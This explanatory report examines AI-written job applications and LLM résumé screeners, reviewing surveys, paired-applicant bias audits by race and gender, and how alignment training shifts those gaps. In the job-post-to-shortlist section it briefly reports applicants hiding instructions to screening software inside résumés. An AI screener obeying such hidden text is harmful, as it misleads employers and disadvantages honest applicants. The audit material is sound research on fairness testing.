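# Bias and lost information when AI writes job applications and AI screens them

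## AI on both sides of a job application

Many job applicants now write their résumés and cover letters with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some employers use the same kind of system to decide which applications a recruiter will read. Employers have long been accused of treating equally able people differently because of race or sex, and the same accusation applies when software does the first reading. A newer problem is that a letter anyone can produce in a minute may tell the employer little about the person who sent it.

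### From job post to shortlist

Suppose a woman applies for a payroll job at a large company. The company's staff may well have used AI to write the job post. In a February 2025 survey by SHRM, the American professional body for human-resources staff, 66% of organisations that recruit with AI used it to write job descriptions, 44% to screen résumés and 29% to communicate with applicants. SHRM reported that the most common uses in 2026 were writing job posts, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews.

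The applicant pastes the post and her old résumé into a chatbot and asks for a version that fits. The model moves her payroll experience to the top, borrows phrases from the post and drafts a cover letter that answers the post's requirements in order. Fitting an application's text to one particular post is called tailoring. Some applicants also hide instructions to the screening software in the résumé, where a human reader will not see them. *'Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters'* (Paoli, 2025) cites a poll by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, in which 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to doing this.

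Her application arrives in an applicant-tracking system, the database an employer uses to store applications and track them through hiring. The system parses the résumé by copying her name, contact details, past jobs and dates into separate fields. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a post by a company that sells résumé checks, describes such systems as "structured data extractors" and warns that they are not smart readers. If an unusual layout leads the parser to put a job title in the wrong field, any later step that relies on the parsed record will use incorrect data.

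A recruiter can read all the applications if there are forty, but a company that receives four hundred may first let software filter, score or sort them. This software isn't always part of the tracking system. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, points out that employers increasingly supplement tracking systems with general-purpose language models not built for hiring, and a manager can do this with a free account. A recruiter then chooses people to interview from the resulting shortlist.

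Vendors often stress that the software makes no final decision. Burleigh (2026) reported in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says the company's AI hiring assistant rejects nobody automatically and only helps to narrow a large pool to the best matches. But narrowing the pool can still amount to rejection, because a recruiter who reads only the top 30 of 400 applications has turned down the other 370.

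A language model may therefore write the job post, the résumé, the cover letter, the answers to written questions and the employer's messages. It may also judge applicants between the tracking system and the shortlist, and again later if it conducts an interview. About 63% of American applicants have had an AI interview, according to a Greenhouse figure cited in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). The applicant and the employer can use the same model, which makes self-preference possible. Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own text over equally good text from a person or another model.

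### How software judges a résumé

The oldest method is the keyword filter. The employer lists terms such as "payroll" and "Excel", and the filter checks which of them appear in each résumé. The rule and its flaws are easy to understand. An applicant who writes "ran monthly wages for 300 staff" gets no credit for payroll, while someone who repeats "payroll" six times does well.

An embedding model works on meaning, at least approximately. It converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software computes one vector for the job post, *j*, and one for each résumé, *r*, and usually compares them by their cosine similarity:

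cos(*r*, *j*) = (*r* · *j*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*j*‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Sorting by this number ranks the résumés, and "wages" now counts as close to "payroll". But the number only measures how similar two texts are, and a résumé can resemble a job post either because the applicant has done the work or because a chatbot copied the post's language into it.

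A general-purpose language model takes the job posting, the résumé and a written instruction, called the prompt, and replies in text. Webster used a prompt that a hiring manager might plausibly write. It describes the model as a recruiter with more than twenty years' experience and asks for a rating from 1 to 100, followed by a justification. A language model generates its reply from beginning to end, so the justification cannot have influenced the rating, although many current models work through a problem before they start to answer.

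The employer could also ask the model to rank a batch of applicants, or to answer yes or no on whether to interview each one. With scores, the employer can apply the same cut-off to everyone. A rank depends on who else is in the batch, so the top applicant in a weak batch may still be unable to do the job. A yes or no answer doesn't show how close the decision was.

A screener is a language model, or a product built on one, that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects applications. A plain keyword filter is not a screener, though one product may well combine the two. Applicants can seldom tell which method they face because, as Walker notes, there is often little transparency about how employers' filtering tools work.

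### How many people use it

Figures on applicants' use of AI come largely from companies with a commercial interest in hiring. Paoli reported that three in four American job seekers in Greenhouse's 2025 poll used AI to polish their applications. Workday (2026), which sells hiring software and is defending a discrimination lawsuit over its screening tools, released a workforce report in October 2026. According to Past the Bots, 84% of job seekers in that report said they had used AI tools in their search. For Britain, Civil Society's *Almost two-thirds of charity job candidates using AI, survey finds* (2026) covers a June 2025 survey by the job board CharityJob. All three surveys found that a majority used AI, but the 84% is probably the least informative figure because it includes people who used AI anywhere in their job search, not only to write applications.

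Employers lag behind applicants in using AI. In December 2025 SHRM surveyed more than 1,700 human-resources professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applications that go through some form of AI is likely to be higher than the share of employers that use it. In Britain, Onrec reports that a 2024 survey by the CIPD, SHRM's counterpart, found that 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning in hiring, up from 16% in 2022.

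Surveys of individual hiring managers give far higher numbers. Burleigh cites a 2025 survey by the consulting company Insight Global in which 99% said they used AI in hiring. Such a survey counts managers who use AI only to schedule interviews, so it is a poor guide to how often AI evaluates applicants.

Survey results conflict on how often AI rejects applicants before a person sees them. In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, 19% of hiring managers said that AI screens out some candidates by rules people set, and only 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review (CPA Practice Advisor, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). But in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human sees them. Differences in wording may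 explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British membership body, surveyed employers in one part of the job market in 2025. *5 trends you need to know from ISE's Recruitment Survey 2025* (Tyler, 2025) reports that more than half of them let automated systems fully manage some aspects of testing, but that AI alone very rarely ran any stage of recruitment. The highest figure was 15%, for game-like assessments. Of the employers surveyed, 62% expected to use AI in recruitment over the next five years.

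### How many applications arrive

ISE also has the longest record of application volume. British employers received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3, 86 in 2022/3 and 140 in each of the next two years, according to Tyler (2025), writing for the higher-education site Wonkhe. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) gives a figure of 141 for 2026. The ISE survey covers mainly large employers, and Tyler gives its base as 155 members with over 1.8 million applications for over 31,000 early-career roles. That is roughly 58 per role, well below 140, so the average depends heavily on which roles are included and how it is calculated.

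Most American counts come from software vendors, each describing its own customers. HR Dive (2026) reported Employ's counts, Walker reported Ashby's, and ICIMS (2026) published its own.

| Vendor | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Median applicants per filled role | 58 (a year earlier) | 69 (October 2026) | Past the Bots |
| Employ | Average applications per job | 207.2 (2024) | 257.6 (2025) | HR Dive |
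| Ashby | Applications per hire | About 100 (early 2021) | About 291 (cited August 2026) | Walker |
| iCIMS | Average applicants per open role | None given | 31 (2026) | ICIMS |

The levels are not comparable. A few very popular posts will raise an average but barely change a median, and a job the employer never fills has applicants but no hire. The direction of change is a better guide, and three of the four vendors show a rise. At the fourth, iCIMS, application volume fell by 10% in April 2026 while job openings rose.

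AI is only one of the causes. Tyler (2026), in *The application explosion*, lists it beside a tighter job market, a habit of applying first and deciding later, and lower academic requirements that let more people apply. Applications per vacancy also go up whenever vacancies go down, with no change in anybody's behaviour. That cannot be the whole story, because 22% of ISE's employers had more applications in 2025 for an unchanged number of vacancies. Still, the British average jumped in a single year and then stayed near 140, while chatbots went on spreading. If AI alone were driving it, one would expect the number to have kept climbing. (Tyler's article also gives a 14% rise for 2025, but this is the mean of the changes at individual employers, a fifth of which saw a fall.)

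### Equal treatment and accurate selection

When AI both writes and screens job applications, the screener may treat equally qualified applicants differently, and the applications may no longer show which applicants are better qualified.

The first question is about bias, meaning a consistent difference in how a screener treats equally qualified applicants who differ in something irrelevant to the job, such as race or gender. Few résumés state an applicant's race, but a name can suggest it. Researchers look for bias with paired-applicant experiments, in which they send applications that differ only in one such detail and compare the decisions.

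In hiring, a signal is something applicants do that shows the employer their ability, because weaker applicants would find it harder to do. The economist Judd Kessler explains in a column for Knowledge at Wharton that the cover letter used to be such a signal, since strong candidates found it easier to write an impressive one. The letter also showed interest in the job, because tailoring it to a particular post took hours and only someone who wanted that job would bother.

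A screener can do well on one question and badly on the other. Suppose four people apply for the payroll job, two who can do the work and two who cannot. The résumés in each pair are identical except for the names, which suggest different ethnic groups. Two imaginary screeners score them as follows.

| Applicant | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, first group | 80 | 90 |
| Qualified, second group | 80 | 82 |
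| Unqualified, first group | 80 | 50 |
| Unqualified, second group | 80 | 42 |

Screener A treats the two groups identically but is useless, because it cannot tell a payroll clerk from someone with no payroll experience. Screener B ranks both qualified applicants above both unqualified ones, but takes eight points off everyone in the second group. Whether that deduction prevents anyone from getting an interview depends on the employer's cut-off. Both qualified applicants pass a cut-off of 60, but only the one from the first group passes a cut-off of 85.

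A system too weak to tell candidates apart, such as Screener A, gives balanced results, and an auditor who checks only for bias mistakes that balance for fairness. Webster calls this error the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends testing such tools for competence as well as bias before anyone relies on them.

If a chatbot turns a strong applicant's notes and a weak applicant's notes into much the same letter, no human or AI screener can tell from the letters which applicant is stronger. Recruiters complain about this. Burleigh reported that Shapero described "a sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar", and ISE (2026) found that AI misconduct and record applications were disrupting graduate recruitment. But Shapero's company sells tools for sorting applicants, and according to Tyler, 93% of employers in ISE's survey a year earlier said they could often or almost always recruit graduates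 of the quality they needed. That is only partly reassuring, because employers don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

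## How a paired-applicant experiment works on a language model

Researchers can seldom tell from an employer's records whether race affected a decision, because real applicants differ in dozens of ways and recruiters see details that are missing from the researchers' data. Economists therefore invent applicants. They write the résumés, randomly assign names that suggest the applicant's race, and count how many applicants of each race employers call. Researchers who audit language models have adopted this design with few changes.

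### Two field experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. Using résumés avoided two problems with earlier studies, which had sent pairs of actors, one Black and one White, to real interviews. The actors were never perfectly matched, and they knew the purpose of the study, which may have changed how they behaved.

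The two economists started with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. They answered most ads with four résumés, two from each pool, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Employers who called to arrange an interview reached a voicemail box.

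The researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to 1,323 ads. Résumés with White names got a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. The callback gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of being advanced to the next stage, was therefore 3.20 percentage points. An applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for applicants with White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for those with Black names.

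Most of the ads gave no information about race, because 83% of the employers called nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured the White applicants and 46 favoured the Black ones. Since some employers favoured each group, a single employer who calls Greg and not Jamal proves very little, and the evidence of bias is the imbalance between the two counts.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a far larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one White name in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days.

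With several hundred applications per company, the researchers could also compare companies. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average near zero can also hide a lot of discrimination by a model that favours one group for some jobs and the other group for other jobs.

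The average racial gap in this experiment is 2.1 points, which Kline and colleagues report in both their abstract and their main regression. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) quote the same figure in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use the gap as the human benchmark for an audit of fourteen language models, but they quote it as 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. When Kline and colleagues separate the effects of company and job title, the mean gap is still 1.96 points. Two figures near 1.6 appear in their work, but they measure other things. One is the gap for a baseline applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé. The other is an average across companies implied by an estimated distribution in the appendix.

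### Building a paired audit

A paired audit is a paired-applicant experiment in which a language model makes the decisions. Gao and colleagues closely follow the design of the 2022 field experiment, and their procedure has six steps.

1. They take 6,007 real entry-level American job posts from the data company Revelio Labs, matched to the mix of companies in the field experiment.
2. For each post they build four pairs of applicant profiles. The two profiles in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender. After they drop the few posts with missing fields, 24,024 pairs from 6,006 posts remain.
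3. One profile in each pair gets a distinctively Black first and last name and the other a distinctively White one, drawn from the lists that the two field experiments used.
4. The prompt casts the model as a hiring manager and asks whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen, with "yes" or "no" as the only permitted answers. The wording is the same for every profile and every model.
5. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero. The model then always gives its most probable answer.
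6. A program records the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and discards replies that contain neither.

The temperature setting affects what the audit can detect. Suppose that changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%. At temperature zero the model gives its more probable answer, so it answers "yes" both times and the pair shows no difference. A much smaller change, from 51% to 49%, flips the answer. The audit therefore detects a name's effect only on applicants near the model's borderline. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that identical requests can return different outputs, and they include a small set of repeated prompts to measure this.

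Some screeners rank candidates instead of answering yes or no. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, audit a pipeline that ranks candidates by the similarity of embeddings. They check whether a candidate stays on the shortlist after the identity cue changes. An identity cue is any detail that suggests an applicant's race, gender or background, such as a name, a pronoun or a membership.

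Yashwant and colleagues use language models to write the test résumés, and they warn that this can spoil an audit in two ways. A model asked to add an identity cue may also make the candidate sound more or less qualified, so they write a neutral résumé first and add the cue in a separate step. If the same family of models both writes and judges the résumés, self-preference may get mixed up with the bias the auditor wants to measure, so they recommend a judge from a different family.

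### From answers to a test statistic

The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. It made the same decision on both profiles in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. The other 1,396 are called discordant pairs because the two matched applications received different decisions. Only the White-named profile advanced in 953 of them, and only the Black-named profile advanced in the other 443.

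Those two counts are enough to calculate the gap. Call them *b* and *c*, and let *n* be the number of pairs. Pairs in which both profiles advance add equally to the two groups' totals, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

callback gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If the names made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favour each side. The test measures how far the actual split lies from an even one:

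χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 in the formula slightly corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A value of 186 corresponds to a split more than 13 standard deviations from even, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The number of discordant pairs alone does not measure bias, because a model can change its answer often when the name changes without favouring either group. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b had twice as many discordant pairs in the same audit, 2,803, but they split almost evenly between the groups and the gap was close to zero.

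McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these are not, because each job post supplies four of them. If something about a post leads the model to favour White names, it may do so in all four pairs, so the audit would contain less information than 24,024 independent pairs. To account for this clustering, Gao and colleagues draw 6,006 posts at random from their sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the gap. They do this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from 1.82 to 2.43 points. A calculation from *b*, *c* and *n* that ignores clustering gives the same interval to two decimal places, so the adjustment made almost no difference for this model. It could matter more in an audit that reused a few job posts thousands of times.

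Testing more models raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, fourteen independent tests of unbiased models would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 14 ≈ 0.0036. Two of the racial gaps in the audit, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019, are significant at the usual threshold but not at the corrected one. Kline and colleagues tested 108 companies and used a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expect about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

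A gap can be statistically significant without being large. Gao and colleagues note that the model's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the human gap, which they give as 1.6. The correct human figure is 2.1, so the two gaps are almost identical. Even this comparison is shaky, because the model advanced far more applicants than the employers did.

| Experiment | Decider | White names advanced | Black names advanced | Gap in points |
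|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Employers in two cities | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Kline and colleagues | 108 large companies | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | About 92% | About 90% | 2.12 |

A White name made an applicant about 9% more likely to advance at the 108 companies, but only about 2% more likely with GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap in rejections was larger for the model, which rejected Black applicants about 25% more often than White ones, while the companies passed over Black applicants about 3% more often. A gap in percentage points should therefore be reported with the underlying rates.

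### What changes when the decider is a model

A human recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters. Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs and never used the same name, phone number or email address twice at one company. Their paired applicants also had different, randomly assigned work histories, so the two groups matched on average across thousands of applications, but the members of each pair did not match exactly.

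If a model receives each profile in a separate request, the first profile can't affect its response to the second. An auditor can therefore submit the same profile twice and change only the name. Apart from random variation in the output, any difference between the two responses comes from the name. Field experiments on employers can't establish this for an individual pair.

Trials on a language model also take less time and labor than trials on employers. Kline and colleagues collected data in 13 separate months and relied on research assistants, volunteers and purpose-built software. Gao and colleagues' audit of a single model estimates the racial gap about as precisely as that entire experiment did, and they audited fourteen models, collecting more than 670,000 decisions on race alone. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests. At this scale, even a gap too small to matter in practice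 can be statistically significant.

The largest difference is whose hiring process the experiment tests. The field experiments tested the employers' actual hiring processes, including any software they used. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through an outside hiring platform, and differences between platforms explained only about a tenth of the variation in racial gaps between companies. (The article prints 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) In a paired audit, the auditor writes the prompt and decides what the model sees. Gao and colleagues gave the models the company, job title, location and date of each post, with no description of the work or its requirements. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, which an employer might well leave on.

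These choices probably help to explain why GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of the profiles. An employer who wants 30 people out of 400 has to be far more selective, and a gap among the weakest tenth of applicants is a poor guide to the gap among the strongest. The wording and format of the question can also affect the results.

### What else a name suggests

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, even though both were far more common among Black babies.

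A name can also suggest social class. Among White girls born in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 84% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70% of Black girls. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 92% and 61%. Choosing racially distinctive names more than doubled the difference in mothers' education, from 14 points to 31. Employers who cared only about class might therefore have produced some of the callback gap.

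The researchers tested whether employers were responding to class by comparing names within each group. If they were, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. In all four groups of names, Black and White, male and female, these names tended to draw slightly fewer, although none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is some evidence against a class effect, but the test had at most nine names per group. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and found no reliable differences in contact rates between names of the same race and sex, which makes it more likely that employers were responding mainly to race.

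Surnames may also suggest origin or religion. The Black surnames in the 2022 experiment include Pierre, Jean and Francois, which may suggest a Haitian family, and Muhammad, which may suggest a Muslim one. The White surnames include Yoder and Stoltzfus, both common among the Amish. Kline and colleagues found no reliable differences between surnames either, but they studied human employers. A language model learns from text in which names appear alongside places, jobs and religions, so it may respond to associations that a busy recruiter would miss. Gao and colleagues report no results for individual names, so their audit cannot separate the effects of origin and religion from the effect of race.

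Models read text in pieces called tokens, and an unusual name is often split into more tokens than a common one. Keita and colleagues cite research in which the number of tokens affected the results of bias tests.

Using many names reduces the effect of any one name's quirks. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, résumés with the name Ebony got callbacks 9.6% of the time and those with the name Emily 7.9%, so a study that used only those two names would have got the direction of the racial gap wrong. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group. But a larger pool cannot remove an association that most of the names in a group share, such as one with lower income.

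Another approach is to add more identity cues. Keita and colleagues gave each applicant pronouns and a line about memberships, such as a society for Black engineers. This makes race clearer, but a professional society may also count as a qualification, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of race from the content of that line. They also asked four models to identify each applicant's group. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions only 8% of the time. In most of the other White cases, they answered that they could not tell. Black and White applicants in such a design therefore differ in how obvious their race is, as well as in race itself.

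An applicant called Lakisha may lose the interview whatever a model infers from her name, but it is unclear who else is affected. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that their result does not represent the average Black applicant, who may not have a distinctively Black name.

### What the method misses in a deployed product

An audit of GPT-3.5-turbo tests the model alone, not the hiring products built on it. A vendor may remove names before the model sees the résumé, supply a detailed list of requirements, or combine the model's score with a keyword filter. The employer then chooses the cut-off, and a recruiter may overrule the ranking. Any of these could shrink a gap that the auditor found in the model, or create one that the auditor did not.

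Kline and colleagues warn that even a field experiment can miss bias that appears later in hiring, such as at the interview, or among applicants stronger or weaker than the invented ones. All three experiments measure invitations to the next stage, not job offers or pay.

Comparing applicants with identical qualifications also cannot reveal a rule that harms one group because of what its members' real résumés contain. Yashwant and colleagues mention a report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". An audit that changed only first names could have missed this rule, because neither version of the résumé would have contained the word. Finding such a rule requires varying other identity cues or comparing groups' selection rates among real applicants, as impact ratios in legally required audits do.

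Screener A from the earlier example would also pass a paired audit, although it cannot recognise a good applicant. Yashwant and colleagues include candidates who do not fit the job, so their audit can detect unqualified people moving up the list as well as qualified people moving down.

An outside researcher can still test a deployed system by applying through the employer's own website, as Kline and colleagues did. The results reflect the prompt, cut-off and recruiter the employer actually uses, but if one group gets fewer callbacks, the researcher cannot tell whether the software or a person caused the difference.

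## What paired audits have found on race and gender

The paired audits of 2024 and early 2025 found gaps in different directions. Larger comparisons published in 2026 suggest that recent models favour Black and female applicants more often than White and male ones when deciding whom to advance. The gaps are usually small, and salary estimates can show the opposite pattern.

### The early audits

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan audited three embedding models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job post. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. In a later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan report that some systems discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black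 men.

Keita and colleagues' review shows that results conflicted more among audits of models that reply in text. An and colleagues (2024) had models write emails telling applicants the hiring decision. The models accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones, but acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt. In a 2025 audit by An and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found moderate differences by race and gender in how models assessed applicants for teaching jobs. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) found biases that followed stereotypes. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites that audit as evidence of discrimination against women, and also cites another 2024 audit that found a bias against men.

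These teams used different models, names and tasks. Nobody could tell from their results whether the models disagreed or the methods did.

A gap between two groups also doesn't show whether the model raised one group's scores or lowered the other's. Webster checked this by including a version of each résumé with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none. One Claude model scored a well-qualified human-resources résumé higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with none.

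### Fourteen models on the same test

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the same job posts, profiles and prompt. For the gender audit, they made a male and a female version of each profile within each race, or 48,048 pairs per model. They report gender results for thirteen of the models.

In the table, a positive gap means more White or male applicants advanced, and a negative gap means more Black or female applicants did. Gaps in bold remain significant after correcting for testing many models. The share advanced comes from the race audit.

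| Model | Release | Share advanced | Race gap in points | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | **+2.12** | **+1.92** |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | **−5.80** |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | **−0.61** | **−1.85** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | **−3.01** | **−0.84** |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | **−0.53** |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
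| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | **−0.68** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | **−1.04** | **−2.12** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | **−0.70** | **−0.41** |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | **−1.04** | **−0.63** |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | **−0.67** | −0.18 |
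| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | **−1.60** | **−0.67** |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

The only 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White and male applicants. Of the thirteen later models, seven favoured Black applicants after the correction and none favoured White applicants. Nine of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, and none favoured men.

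Most of these gaps are small. Among the later models, only Llama-3.1-8B has a racial gap larger than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The largest gap in the table is Claude 3 Haiku's, at 5.80 points in favor of women. That model advanced only a quarter of all profiles, roughly 28% of women and 22% of men.

Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women's names, which they take as a sign that one mechanism shifts both gaps. They give no correlation coefficient, but the figures in their tables imply one of about 0.31, or −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, then, the size of the racial gap does not predict the size of the gender gap. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap and no clear racial gap.

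### Did newer models reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues call their result a reversal across model generations, but their evidence on the earlier generation comes from a single model. Their evidence on recent models is fairly strong, because thirteen models from eight developers produced no significant gap in favour of White or male applicants.

Other audits of models from the same period had different results. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Taken together, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable bias on race or gender in a small number of models, although Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that study also differed in education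 and experience. It is therefore doubtful that the models of 2023 generally favoured men, and unknown whether they generally favoured White applicants.

The gaps also do not shrink steadily with time. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest racial gap among the thirteen later models. Meta's two models came out four months apart, but one has a racial gap of 3.01 points and the other's is close to zero. The three closed OpenAI models, however, are consistent with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality.

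Many of the models tested are small or cheap, including ones with "mini", "flash" or "Haiku" in their names. An employer with thousands of applications to sort might well choose one of these, but the results may not carry over to larger models. It is also unclear how stable the test is, because GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of profiles in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, with the same job posts and prompt. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap they measured between groups.

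They also used a single prompt and gave the models very little information about each job. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context and found gaps of up to 12 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, found no gap that survived correction in 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

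At least one recent audit found gaps in the older direction, against women and non-White candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, varying the wording of the job post. Assertive wording lowered female candidates' scores, and wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered non-White candidates' scores by a larger amount. The experiments stated the candidate's race or gender outright, and the effect came mainly from that label. A model that slightly favours Black applicants for one job post may therefore penalise them for another.

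### What alignment training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then train it on selected examples and ratings to follow instructions and respect norms, a stage called post-training or alignment. Gao and colleagues propose that changes in alignment caused the reversal, but they didn't test the idea, which would require comparing the same model before and after alignment.

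Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, made that comparison for ten matched pairs. They audited 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on jobs in 177 occupations. Each model read two résumés and chose one. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, so the model did not have to infer them from a name.

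The two candidates also differed in their qualifications. To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

ln [*P*(choose *i*) / *P*(choose *j*)] = *β* × (difference in group) + *δ* × (difference in qualifications)

The coefficient *β* measures how much membership of a group affects a model's choice. Across the 20 aligned models, *β* was 0.119 for women, which means these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (*e*^0.119 ≈ 1.13). They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and candidates who reported a disability 6% less often than those who reported none.

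The next table shows the weights in the ten matched pairs.

| Difference between candidates | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Female, not male | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| Black, not White | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| Disabled, not non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 |

Alignment increased the advantages of women and Black candidates by about 400%, the amplification referred to in the paper's title. But the weight on education grew almost as much. Being female was worth about 1.2 years of education before alignment and 1.3 years after it. Relative to the other qualifications, the advantages grew more, though at most by about half. The base models had chosen almost at random, and alignment made them respond more strongly to nearly everything in the résumé. Even so, it widened the differences in candidates' chances of selection by race and gender.

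The base models in the table already slightly favored women and Black candidates. This is some evidence against the theory that models absorb a pro-White bias from ordinary text and alignment then reverses it.

Bone and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ten downloadable models from 2025 or later, but conveyed race and gender through names. After alignment, five of the ten significantly favoured Black candidates and eight favoured women. None favoured White or male candidates. On average, alignment moved the racial gap by 1.5 points towards Black candidates. Nearly all of that shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base models had disadvantaged Black candidates by about 7 points. The average shift towards women was 1.1 points, or 0.5 without one outlier.

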